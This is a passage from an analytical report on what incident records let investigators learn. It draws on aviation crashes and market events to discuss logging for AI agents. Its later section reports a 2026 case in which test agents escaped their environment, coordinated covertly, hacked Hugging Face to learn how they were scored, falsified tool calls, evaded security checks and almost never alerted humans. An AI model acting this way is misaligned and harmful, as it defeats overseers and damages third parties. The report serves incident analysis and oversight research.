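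Later that month the government told India's Supreme Court that four simulation tests had taken place and that a draft final report would be ready in October (The Pioneer, *Final report of AAIB in Ahmedabad plane crash to be filed*, 2026). On 18 November the government said only that the investigation was in its final stage (Business Standard, *Investigation into deadly Air India crash in final stage, says govt*, 2026).

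The case was before the court partly because the captain's father wanted an independent investigation. The AAIB replied that the law absolutely prohibits giving the voice recording to an outside committee or the public, according to The Pioneer's *Draft final probe report in Ahmedabad plane crash to be ready* (2026). The father therefore has to trust the investigators' account of the recording.

### The argument over cockpit video

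A cockpit camera might have shown whether someone moved the fuel switches. The NTSB has asked for cockpit image recorders on airliners since 2000, the year after EgyptAir Flight 990 dived into the Atlantic with 217 people aboard. The plane's data recorder recorded the controls pushing the nose down and the engine switches moving to cutoff. The NTSB concluded that a co-pilot's control inputs caused the crash but could not determine why he made them. Egyptian investigators studied the same data and blamed a mechanical fault.

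Cockpit video has already helped investigators of crashes involving smaller aircraft. In 2013 a police helicopter in Alaska crashed at night in bad weather, and all three people aboard died. A cockpit camera had recorded the pilot operating a knob that resets the attitude indicator, the instrument that shows whether an aircraft is level. Using the knob while the helicopter was tilted made the instrument display a false horizon. A conventional flight recorder would probably not have captured this, because few designers would think to record that knob separately. The investigators still had to infer why the pilot had used it.

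Pilots' unions have the same fears about how employers and prosecutors would use cockpit video as they have about voice recordings. They also argue that video is more intrusive than sound, that a leak could show a crew's last moments to their families and the public, and that viewers will read too much into gestures. The Air Line Pilots Association, the largest American pilots' union, has argued that airlines would do more good by spending the money on better data and accident-prevention programmes.

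Some of these objections depend on where the camera points. ICAO's guidance allows designers to leave the pilots' heads and shoulders out of the picture, which would still show the switches and any hand that touched them. Indian law already bars disclosing cockpit images as well as sound. Neither measure removes the risk of a leak. On balance, the case for video is strong where the dispute is over who or what moved a control, as with Air India 171, though video would add much less about motive.

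### Data from uneventful flights

Airlines also use flight data to look for patterns across many flights before anything goes wrong, whereas an accident investigator studies one flight closely. After routine flights they copy the data, often from a quick access recorder, which is easier to reach than the crash-protected one. Software then searches for events such as hard landings, late descents and fast approaches. If many approaches to one runway are too fast, the airline can look for the reason and change its procedures or training. ICAO's standards require operators of large airliners to run such a programme. In the United States it is voluntary, and the FAA agrees not to use the data to punish airlines or pilots, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

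The two kinds of inquiry can support each other, as they did after a 2014 crash in Massachusetts. A Gulfstream business jet failed to take off from Bedford because the crew had left a lock on its flight controls, and all seven people aboard died. The checklist required the pilots to move the controls through their full range before take-off, which would have revealed the problem. The quick access recorder held data from the aircraft's earlier flights, and the NTSB found that the pilots had skipped the full check before 98% of their previous 175 take-offs.

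This showed that the omission was a habit, but not whether other crews shared it. The NTSB asked the National Business Aviation Association, a trade group, to find out. The group obtained data from 143,756 business flights and reported in 2016 that crews had made only a partial check before about 16% of take-offs and no check before 2%. Safety researchers want the same kind of figure for AI agents, such as the proportion of runs in which an agent skips a required confirmation without causing harm.

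That figure was fairly easy to obtain because the control surfaces move to their limits and back during the check, and software can find this pattern in thousands of flights without any information about the crew. A flight monitoring programme is also limited to what the recorder stores. The United 585 aircraft recorded five parameters, and no analysis of them could have confirmed the rudder movements that crews reported the week before the crash.

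### How a gap in the records becomes a rule

These improvements usually began with a recommendation from the NTSB and ended with a rule from the FAA, often much later.

| Gap | NTSB recommendation | US rule |
|---|---|---|
| No data on control inputs and surfaces | 1995 | 1997, with refits due by 2001 |
| Further data specific to the 737's rudder | 1999 | 2008 |
| Voice recorders that stop when power fails | 1999 | 2008, for new aircraft from 2010 |
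| Smoothed data on control surfaces | 2003 | 2010 |
| Voice recordings limited to two hours | 2018 | 2026, after Congress required it in 2024 |
| No view of the pilots' actions | 2000 | None |

The NTSB cannot order any of these changes. The Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, must answer its recommendations within 90 days but may reject them. The NTSB's influence comes largely from its independence. It does not build aircraft, run airlines or write the recorder rules, so it has little to lose by reporting that a recorder met the rules but was inadequate. It also publishes reports when it cannot determine a cause, as it did in its first report on United 585. A manufacturer that investigated its own product in private would have less reason to tell a regulator that the required data were not enough to determine the cause.

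Under the AI Act, providers investigate their own serious incidents, and the authority that receives their reports also enforces the law. The Act gives neither the specific task of comparing investigations across companies and recommending what logs should contain. Authorities could do this, and the standards bodies could act on what the authorities learn, but the Act does not set up an equivalent of the NTSB.

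Aviation regulators also had more time to improve their recording rules than AI regulators may have. A 737 can fly for 25 years, so a parameter that regulators add after a decade still helps investigators with many aircraft of the same design. AI companies replace their models within months and often change the surrounding software even faster. If a logging rule for agents took as long to improve as the recording rule for the 737's rudder, the agents that exposed the gap would no longer be in use.

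## What market investigations got from mandated trade records

Unlike the investigators of United 585, who had too few measurements, the officials who studied the market crash of 6 May 2010 had billions of records, but these came from many exchanges and brokers and did not fit together. That afternoon, American share indexes fell about 5% in five minutes and recovered soon afterwards. More than 300 shares and funds fell by over 60%, and some sold for a penny moments after selling for $30 or more.

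### Reconstructing the crash of May 2010

The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) shared the inquiry. The SEC oversees trading in shares, and the CFTC oversees futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed today. The contract at the centre of the crash was the E-mini, whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

The CFTC had the easier task because the E-mini trades on a single exchange, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Twelve days after the crash, the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) described one account that sold E-minis from about 2:32 to 2:51 p.m., bought none, and made up about 9% of the volume in that time. Staff found it by examining the ten largest buyers and ten largest sellers among thousands of accounts. But they still had six working hypotheses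 about the crash. They had found no sign of a typing error, hacking or terrorism, though they could not completely rule these out.

Stock trading was much harder to reconstruct because it was spread across dozens of venues. The electronic blue sheets gave the date of each trade but not the time, so they were useless for a crash that lasted minutes. Several exchanges kept their own audit trails, in different formats. The SEC explained when it adopted Rule 613 that its staff had tried to combine these trails to rebuild the order books for thousands of stocks. An order book lists the offers to buy and sell that are waiting for a match, and shows how much buying interest remains at each price. The staff failed because they could not remove duplicate orders or put events from different sources in the right sequence.

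Staff fell back on order book data that four exchanges could supply directly. The data came to more than 5.3 billion records, and testing even a small change in how staff combined them took significant computer time. The work took nearly five months and still covered only an estimated 90% of the day's orders and trades.

The reconstruction showed that buyers disappeared from E-mini futures before they disappeared from shares. The CFTC had finished a second-by-second analysis of the E-mini order book by early July, but nobody could establish the sequence until the SEC had a similar analysis for shares. The sequence fits the view that the trouble spread from futures to shares, although it does not prove it on its own.

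The two agencies' staffs published their joint report on 30 September 2010. It described a large mutual fund group that wanted to protect its shareholdings against a fall in the market. At 2:32 p.m. the group started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. When other traders began passing the contracts rapidly among themselves, volume rose, so the program sold faster into a falling market. By 2:45 p.m. it had sold about 35,000 contracts, and less than 1% of the morning's buying interest was left in the order book. The exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

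Trade records could show that one account sold a steady share of the volume, but not that the investor wanted to protect its other holdings or that somebody had told the program to ignore the price. The agencies also conducted what Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chair, called "extensive interviews with market participants", according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC, CFTC to Issue September Report on 'Flash Crash'* (2010).

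### What account numbers added

Many people blamed the crash on high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. In *The Flash Crash* (2010), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined that claim using the exchange's audit trail for 3 to 6 May. The data showed the order of trades within each second, the account on each side and which side had accepted the other's standing offer.

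The trade records let the economists sort traders by how they behaved instead of what they called themselves. Of the 15,422 traders active in the contract on the day of the crash, only 16 counted as high-frequency traders, according to slides for *The Flash Crash*. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these firms had not caused the crash but had made it worse. As buying interest dwindled, they took the last contracts available at the best price just before the price moved, which left slower traders with a worse one. An investigator who had only prices and volumes could not have separated those 16 accounts from the rest.

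This work gives the joint report less independent support than it might seem to, because all four economists had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the joint report drew partly on an early version of their analysis. Outsiders also found it hard to extend the work, because researchers had no right to see the records and the CFTC ended academic access after the first results came out. Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that they therefore could not directly estimate what high-frequency trading cost other firms.

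### How the crash shaped Rule 613

The SEC proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail on 26 May 2010, 20 days after the crash, so its staff had probably been working on the idea already. How long it took to reconstruct the crash then became one of the main arguments for adopting the rule. In 2012 the SEC wrote that a consolidated trail would probably have let regulators do the same analysis much faster, and would have shortened the time that they and the public went without knowing what had happened.

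The original proposal also required firms to report in real time, and the SEC estimated that such a system would cost about $4 billion to build. After firms objected, the SEC dropped that requirement and asked for reports by the next morning instead. The change mattered little for reconstructing a crash, since the delay in 2010 came from the months spent matching records.

The rule's larger gap is that it leaves out futures, which are outside the SEC's jurisdiction. If the audit trail had existed in 2010, it would have sped up the inquiry into shares, but staff would still have needed the CFTC's data to learn that the trouble showed up first in E-mini futures. A logging mandate for AI could have the same weakness. If a general email assistant passes a corrupted document to a hiring agent, the AI Act's logging duty may cover only the hiring agent.

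The SEC also wanted the trail to identify customers, because the older audit trails generally identified only the broker. When a broker's orders are viewed together, they can look manipulative even if no customer did anything wrong, or they can hide one customer's scheme among other customers' legitimate orders. An AI company that logs only which business used its model would have the same problem if that business ran hundreds of agents for different people.

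### Navinder Sarao's orders and emails

In 2015 American authorities accused Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his home in Britain, of manipulating the market for years and contributing to the crash. The CFTC's civil complaint (2015) listed 12 days as examples, including 6 May 2010. The criminal indictment, *United States of America v. Navinder Singh Sarao* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2015), explains how the scheme worked.

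Sarao placed several very large sell orders at once, a few price steps above the lowest asking price. Other traders saw what looked like heavy supply, which tended to push the price down. His software kept moving the orders as the market moved, so buyers almost never reached them. While these orders were in place, he sold contracts and bought them back at slightly lower prices. He then cancelled the large orders.

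The exchange's order messages contained this pattern in detail. On the day of the crash, Sarao placed five sell orders of about 600 contracts each at 12:17 p.m. New York time, and later added a sixth. The average order was about seven contracts. While active, his orders made up 20% to 29% of all the E-minis on offer. He replaced or modified them more than 19,000 times, then cancelled them all at 2:40 p.m. None had traded, so a file of completed trades would not have included them.

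The times also make it unlikely that Sarao alone caused the crash. He withdrew his largest orders about five minutes before the E-mini hit bottom. The indictment's claim that he "contributed" to the imbalance is still plausible, because he continued a second, smaller pattern of orders until about 2:45 p.m. and the earlier pressure may have left the market more fragile.

The pattern alone did not prove a crime, because American law defines spoofing as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Traders often cancel orders for honest reasons, such as a change in the news, and an order message has no field for the trader's intent. Sarao gave Britain's financial regulator an innocent explanation, saying that he sometimes placed orders away from the market price to catch brief jumps.

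His emails undermined that explanation. Early in 2009 he asked a programmer to adapt his trading software and wrote, "If I am short I want to spoof it". He asked for a "cancel if close" function, which would withdraw an order when the market price approached it. He wanted to vary the size of his orders so that other traders would not notice, and he complained that he was "getting hit on my spoofs all the time", meaning that people were accepting offers he had never wanted to honour. He wrote this more than a year before the crash and was relying on the programmer to build what he needed, so he had little reason to misdescribe what he wanted.

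The evidence also showed that Sarao had made false statements about how he traded. In July 2010, after the German exchange Eurex asked about his cancellations, he said he entered and deleted every order by hand. His emails from the previous year described the automation he had commissioned, and according to the indictment, more than 99% of his layered orders in early 2014 came from an automated program. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*, he pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in November 2016, so the evidence was never tested at trial.

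The authorities had the order data years before 2015. The CFTC had analysed the full E-mini order book for the day of the crash within about two months, and the CME had questioned Sarao about other cancelled orders as early as March 2009. Complete records do not help much until somebody knows which pattern to look for. By 2015 investigators had help identifying the pattern. An affidavit in the U.S. Department of Justice's original complaint refers to consultants who had reviewed the trading and order book data.

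### Why a reasoning trace differs from an email

An AI agent's tool calls resemble Sarao's order messages. They show what happened and in what sequence, and a long enough pattern can make an innocent explanation hard to believe. The agent's reasoning trace only partly resembles his emails.

Sarao's emails went to a programmer who had to understand them to build the software they described. Investigators could compare the emails with the software and the software with the orders. An AI agent's trace is part of the process that produces its action, so it may be closer to the decision than any email, but it can also omit what determined the decision. If a trace contains a plan to delete a file and the next tool call deletes it, the match is good evidence that the plan influenced the action. Rerunning the agent with that passage removed would test this further.

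A trace also differs from testimony because a court can put a witness under oath, let lawyers question the account, and punish a lie, but can do none of this with a trace. An investigator can ask the model afterwards why it acted as it did, but the answer is newly generated text and may be no more reliable than what Sarao told Eurex.

The closest match for the emails is often something people wrote, such as the system prompt, the user's request, or messages between developers about what the scaffold should do. If a manager told a developer to let a purchasing agent skip approvals, that message would be evidence of the manager's intent, just as Sarao's request for "cancel if close" was evidence of his. It would not explain why the model chose a particular purchase.

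### Knight Capital's forgotten code

On 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, a large American broker, spent about 45 minutes buying and selling shares by mistake. No customer had asked for the trades, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the cause. The order settled the case, and Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

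The fault was in a program that split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. Knight had written new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors, which began that morning. The new code reused a software switch that had once turned on an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers. In 2005 the firm had moved the code that signalled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg afterward.

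In the last days of July, a technician installed the new code on seven of eight servers and missed the last one. When the market opened, the seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth the switch turned on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because the check that would have stopped it no longer worked.

The server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering over 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by over 10%.

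Trade records could establish those figures, and the links between parent and child orders would have pointed to the program that split the parent orders. But the cause was in the software's history, so investigators had to learn which code was on which server, what Knight had changed seven years earlier and whether anyone had checked the installation. Knight had no written rule requiring a second technician to review the work, and the SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the failure.

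Knight's systems had also produced a warning. Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the order program and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody used them to diagnose the fault after trading began.

Staff then made the problem worse while trying to fix it. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which started the old function on those servers too. The unwanted shares were accumulating in an account that also held positions from other sources, and staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. A record linking each trade to a server and a code version might have prevented this mistake.

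AI companies can run into the same problem when they update a scaffold or a model in stages. At Knight, a log that copied the version number from the release plan would have been wrong for the eighth server, which sent the faulty orders. The version in an agent's log should come from the software that handled the run.

### GameStop and the Consolidated Audit Trail

In January 2021 the share price of GameStop, a video game retailer, rose enormously as small investors rushed to buy. The SEC (2021) published a staff report on the episode that October. The Consolidated Audit Trail was unfinished, but staff could already use it to follow activity across brokers.

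The Consolidated Audit Trail let SEC staff count the accounts that traded GameStop each day in January 2021. The number rose from fewer than 10,000 at the start of the month to nearly 900,000 on 27 January. With blue sheets, the older system for requesting trade records, staff would have had to ask each broker separately and then match the answers.

Staff could also test a popular explanation for the rise, that funds which had sold GameStop shares short were rushing to buy them back. These funds had borrowed shares and sold them, hoping to buy them back more cheaply. Staff did find such buying during some of the sharp rises, but it was a small part of all purchases, and the price stayed high after the direct effect of this buying should have faded. Staff attributed the lasting rise to enthusiasm for the stock, which the trail does not record.

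The law firm Goodwin (2021) described the report as "little more than a secondhand retelling of events" along with a beginner's guide to market structure. That seems too harsh on the findings about accounts and short sellers, which outsiders could not have produced from public prices, but it is fairer as a criticism of how little the report explains. The report also left gaps in the data for others to fill. The Investment Adviser Association, a trade group, notes that the staff wanted better reporting of short selling so that the SEC could monitor how it interacts with prices.

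### The proposal to open up trading code

The CFTC once tried to learn more about the reasons behind automated trades. Its proposed Regulation Automated Trading, published in December 2015 and revised in November 2016, would have required many trading firms to keep a repository of their algorithms' source code. CFTC staff could have inspected the code without a subpoena, according to Davis Polk's *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal*.

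Investigators can learn things from code that order records don't show. For example, a function that withdraws an order whenever somebody might accept it is strong evidence that the trader never wanted the trade. A code repository would have been less useful in the Knight case, because it would normally contain the code the firm meant to run, and the failure came from old code on one server.

Firms regarded their code as among their most valuable secrets and feared losing control of it. Critics also argued that the government should have to justify each demand for code. Brian Quintenz, a CFTC commissioner, called the plan a "significant, and likely unconstitutional, overreach", as quoted by FIA, the futures industry's trade association. In its withdrawal notice, the CFTC (2020) recorded complaints that the proposal as a whole was too prescriptive, might duplicate existing controls and would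 cost more than it was worth.

The commissioners voted three to two to withdraw the proposal on 25 June 2020, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC Cancels and Replaces Proposed Regulation AT*. They proposed broad principles for exchanges to apply instead. The agency could still seek trading code by subpoena in a particular case, but it could get the code that was running at the time only if the firm had kept that version.

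AI companies can make the same argument about trade secrets, and a rule that preserved code without giving regulators routine access would address much of that concern. Investigators can read a scaffold's code as they would a trading program's, but a model's behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights that nobody can read as instructions. Keeping a copy of the model is useful mainly because investigators can run it again.

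### Where the explanations came from

Once linked, trade and order records were most useful for showing who did what, in what sequence and across which firms. They remained reliable when the trader lied, and in the GameStop case they provided evidence against a widely believed explanation. Investigators used interviews, emails and the history of a firm's software to find the reasons behind the trades.

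Trade reporting rules did not require anyone to save most of that other evidence. It often survives because businesses keep emails and code for their own purposes, and regulators can legally demand it. An AI company may have no comparable reason to keep an agent's transcripts. If a logging rule for agents copied only the fields of a trade report, the evidence about causes would depend on what each company happened to save. MiFID II partly avoids this problem by requiring firms to record calls and messages.

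## The investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. No logging mandate specified what OpenAI had to record about these agents, and lawyers dispute whether the AI Act obliged it to report the incident. But the company had kept full transcripts for its own research and let outside investigators read more than a thousand of them. The case is therefore a good test of how much investigators can learn from records far richer than Article 12 clearly requires.

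### What the agents did

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tests of hacking skill. In each test, an agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and must use the flaw to retrieve a secret string, called a "flag". According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the tests have never been solved by any model, and some of them may be impossible.

OpenAI restarted these tests on 7 July after a short pause and ran tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without open access to the internet. But the agents all downloaded software packages from the same internal server, and some discovered they could leave messages for each other there. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that used the server as a message board. These agents posted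 more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about ways to fool the program that scored the tests.

On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that somebody had exposed online. The next morning, agents tricked Hugging Face's servers into disclosing confidential data, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands there. About 700 agents joined the attack. They gained administrator-level access to part of the company's infrastructure and copied private code before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

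About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public, with some of its usual safeguards turned off for the test.

### Warning signs from May to July

OpenAI had signs of trouble two months before the attack. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note on the package server asking other agents for a missing file. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission.

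On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about an agent scanning the internal network. Staff traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and worked out that agents were using the package server as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. A week later the agents' traffic knocked the server offline. Staff found that an intruder had administrator control of the server, so they rebuilt it, blocked the route the agents had used and restarted the tests. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July. OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the message board.

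Hugging Face was meanwhile investigating the breach of its own systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole intrusion, but the company did not yet know whose agents they were. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether its own data was safe.

OpenAI had another security alert on 19 July. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it already had (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). In its own inquiry, Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. On 20 July the two companies realised that they were probably investigating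 the same incident.

Hugging Face could not have made the connection as easily because it could not see OpenAI's test environment. OpenAI had transcripts in which agents discussed Hugging Face by name, but nobody had read them looking for that connection. As with Navinder Sarao's orders, complete records were of little use until somebody knew what to look for.

OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of reasoning traces and says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI reached this conclusion after learning what had happened, and an alert helps only if staff act on it. The staff who investigated the alert in June let the run continue.

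### Getting a complete set of transcripts

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, the nonprofit that had called for independent access after the hack, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

The investigation's two main sources were a set of transcripts with full reasoning traces and a copy of the message board, which had 1.2 million entries. Most of the entries were fragments of about 6,000 files, because the agents had to split anything long across many entries. About 63,000 were ordinary messages.

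OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's systems. To find out what this selection had missed, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they found the matching transcript for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts it had provided contained roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

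For the third visit, OpenAI ran a much simpler search for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's address, and found 1,196. Together with the earlier set, which partly overlapped, this gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts. They repeated their test on 100 random messages and found the exact action behind 93 and the probable author of six more. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. Most of the rest was missing because some agents' machines had reset, which erased recent entries, or because a transcript ended early.

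The larger set allowed the investigators to correct at least one basic misunderstanding. "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the messages, was the name of an agent, usually one that gave hundreds of assignments to others. The investigators had assumed it was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. When a company picks out records that match its current theory of an incident, it may leave out the ones that would change the theory.

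The investigators could measure what was missing only because they had the board as well as the transcripts. They could count the messages on the board whose authors did not appear in the set of transcripts. With the transcripts alone, they would have had to take OpenAI's word that the selection was complete.

### Reconstructing the times

The transcripts included an approximate start and end time for each run, but no times for the actions in between. OpenAI said that it could not recover the missing times with the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent had received the time, for example by running a command that displays the date. They estimated the time of each action between two such moments from its position in the sequence.

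OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 actions to check the investigators' figures. The figures were right to within seconds where the agent had seen the time, and the estimates for actions in between were right to within a few minutes. The investigators also hid about 139,000 known times one by one and predicted each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and the largest was about nine hours. Known times tend to come in clusters, so the median is a poor guide to accuracy over long stretches without one.

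Estimates of this quality can establish the main sequence of events in an attack that lasted several days. They are less reliable for determining which of two agents produced an idea first, or whether one had read the other's message before acting.

Exact times can mislead too if the log doesn't show what an action was for. OpenAI's table of events puts the first message on the rebuilt server at 16:01 UTC on 8 July, but Wijk and colleagues put the first message on the main board at about 23:00. The two accounts probably describe different events. The agents wrote their messages as folder names, and the agent that started the board had created folders as an experiment about seven hours before it used one to ask for help. A server log would list both the experiment and the request for help as new folders.

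### AI agents as readers

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, too much for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The agents searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents at a cost to their own task, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

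Wijk and colleagues say these agents were often unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The agent that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second agent suggested that the summarising agent had overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

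GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. The investigators did not notice it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have caught a lie. A model from another developer could have provided a useful second opinion. Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open-source model, in its own investigation, according to its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). OpenAI could have run such a model on its own machines without sending the transcripts outside the company.

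### Why the agents attacked

Despite these weaknesses, the transcripts supported Wijk and colleagues' conclusion that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym was scored. Investigators could hardly have reached that explanation without the transcripts.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flags without using the intended flaws. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer they expected, and they hoped that data on Hugging Face would reveal how it worked.

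The AI readers examined 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time and judged that 97 were interested in the scorer. They classed interest in the scorer as the main motive for about 60%, and the search for solutions or other agents' transcripts as the main motive for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they warn that the two motives were often hard to separate. The agents' messages to each other about the scorer, and the large joint projects they organised to get around it, also support the investigators' explanation.

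OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions and describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal them. What OpenAI should fix depends on which account is correct. Better protection for the answers would not have stopped agents that already had the flags. Removing the impossible tests, or telling agents truthfully how OpenAI would score them, might have done more.

The reasoning traces also contain evidence that many agents knew they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did. This may be the most useful number in the report for a safety researcher, because it measures how rarely agents considered alerting anyone. Finding it required the full text of nearly every run.

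### The need for a second record

Over 7% of the transcripts contained falsified tool calls, all of them small tests as far as the investigators could find. They saw no sign that any agent had used the technique to conceal something important, but a more successful attempt might have left no trace. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the investigators' finding unless those logs differ from the transcripts the investigators read, or the two reports describe different attempts. Wijk and colleagues could not resolve this because they did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside their remit.

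If an AI agent can influence its own record, investigators need a second record from somewhere the agent cannot reach. Tamper-evident storage is not enough, because it protects an entry only after it is written, and the entry may already be false. For a payment agent, the second record could be the bank's list of payments, which an investigator could compare with the tool calls in the agent's transcript to look for payments that appear in only one.

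The message board was not fully independent of the agents. They obtained administrator access to its server on 13 July and again on 19 July, and OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July. The transcripts available to the investigators showed agents trying and failing to delete messages. But the investigators had no transcripts from 19 July, so they could not rule out later changes.

Hugging Face's records were a more useful check, although the agents had also gained access to some of its systems. Wijk and colleagues relied on the companies' timelines for some technical details of what happened on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face's account also agrees with the transcripts about when the company cut the agents off.

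In September, researchers from Parse, Palisade Research and other groups published another reconstruction, based on traces the agents had left in public. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reports that the agents ignored a warning from Hugging Face, searched its internal Slack messages for information about their test and tried to remove traces of their work. That last finding seems to conflict with Wijk and colleagues' impression that the agents rarely tried to hide from people. Both could be right, because the agents often tried to get past automated security checks, and a deletion alone does not show whether an agent was hiding from people or from those checks.

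This public record existed only because the agents had used outside websites to store files and relay commands. If an agent did all its damage inside one company's network, outsiders would have no comparable record.

### What the investigators could not examine

The investigators had no access to the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it prevented the investigators from putting the model back in the same situation, telling it that nobody would check its transcript, and seeing whether it still joined the attack. OpenAI kept the model in restricted storage, so somebody could still run that experiment.

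They also could not study how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI did, and reports that cheating and attempts to break into surrounding systems became more common over training runs that contributed to the model. Training sometimes rewarded this behaviour. For example, one agent that had to recreate a piece of software found a way to copy the original and received a positive score. This may be the most important part of the explanation for preventing a repeat, but no outsider has checked OpenAI's account.

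OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the first message boards in May and the agents' break-in to more of OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July. Even within the period it covered, the investigators saw only one transcript and no messages from the old board for the days before 6 July, when OpenAI switched to the rebuilt server. OpenAI says it preserved the old server's storage, so some of that evidence may still exist.

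### The dispute over OpenAI's terms

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked to add about whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed to the agents' behaviour. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it commented on several drafts. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages from the reasoning traces, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, where some of the others are paraphrased. OpenAI also removed details of how the main model had been trained and used. The public report states on its first page that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it.

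In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) was far more impressed by the outside investigators' report than by OpenAI's own. He complained that OpenAI had left most of the main questions unanswered and had shown little self-reflection about its decisions and safety culture. The outside investigators could not fill that gap because their terms excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident and its planned repairs. The public therefore has a detailed independent account of why the agents attacked, but only OpenAI's account of why its staff let the run continue on 27 June.

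Wijk and colleagues describe their access favourably. They took no payment apart from the computing credits. When they wrote in their drafts that the data might be incomplete, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually provided a much larger set. Nine OpenAI researchers answered questions at some length. The investigators call the exercise an excellent precedent.

The investigators also acknowledge a conflict of interest. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They say this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and editing, although they stand by their conclusions. Their openness makes the report more credible, but METR still depends on the goodwill of the companies it investigates. It could not have started without OpenAI's consent, whereas the NTSB does not need an airline's goodwill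 to obtain a flight recorder.

### The seven tests and a bare event log

The table applies the seven tests of a useful record to the evidence the investigators had. The last column covers the hypothetical case where they had only an event log.

| Test | Transcripts and message board | Event log alone |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Strong: full reasoning, commands and messages | Weak: new folders, without the messages in their names |
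| Coverage | Good after the third visit, at a bit over 90% of board activity | Possibly better, if a separate system kept the log when agents' machines reset |
| Timing | Mixed: no times for single actions, but good estimates in most places | Strong: an exact time for each action |
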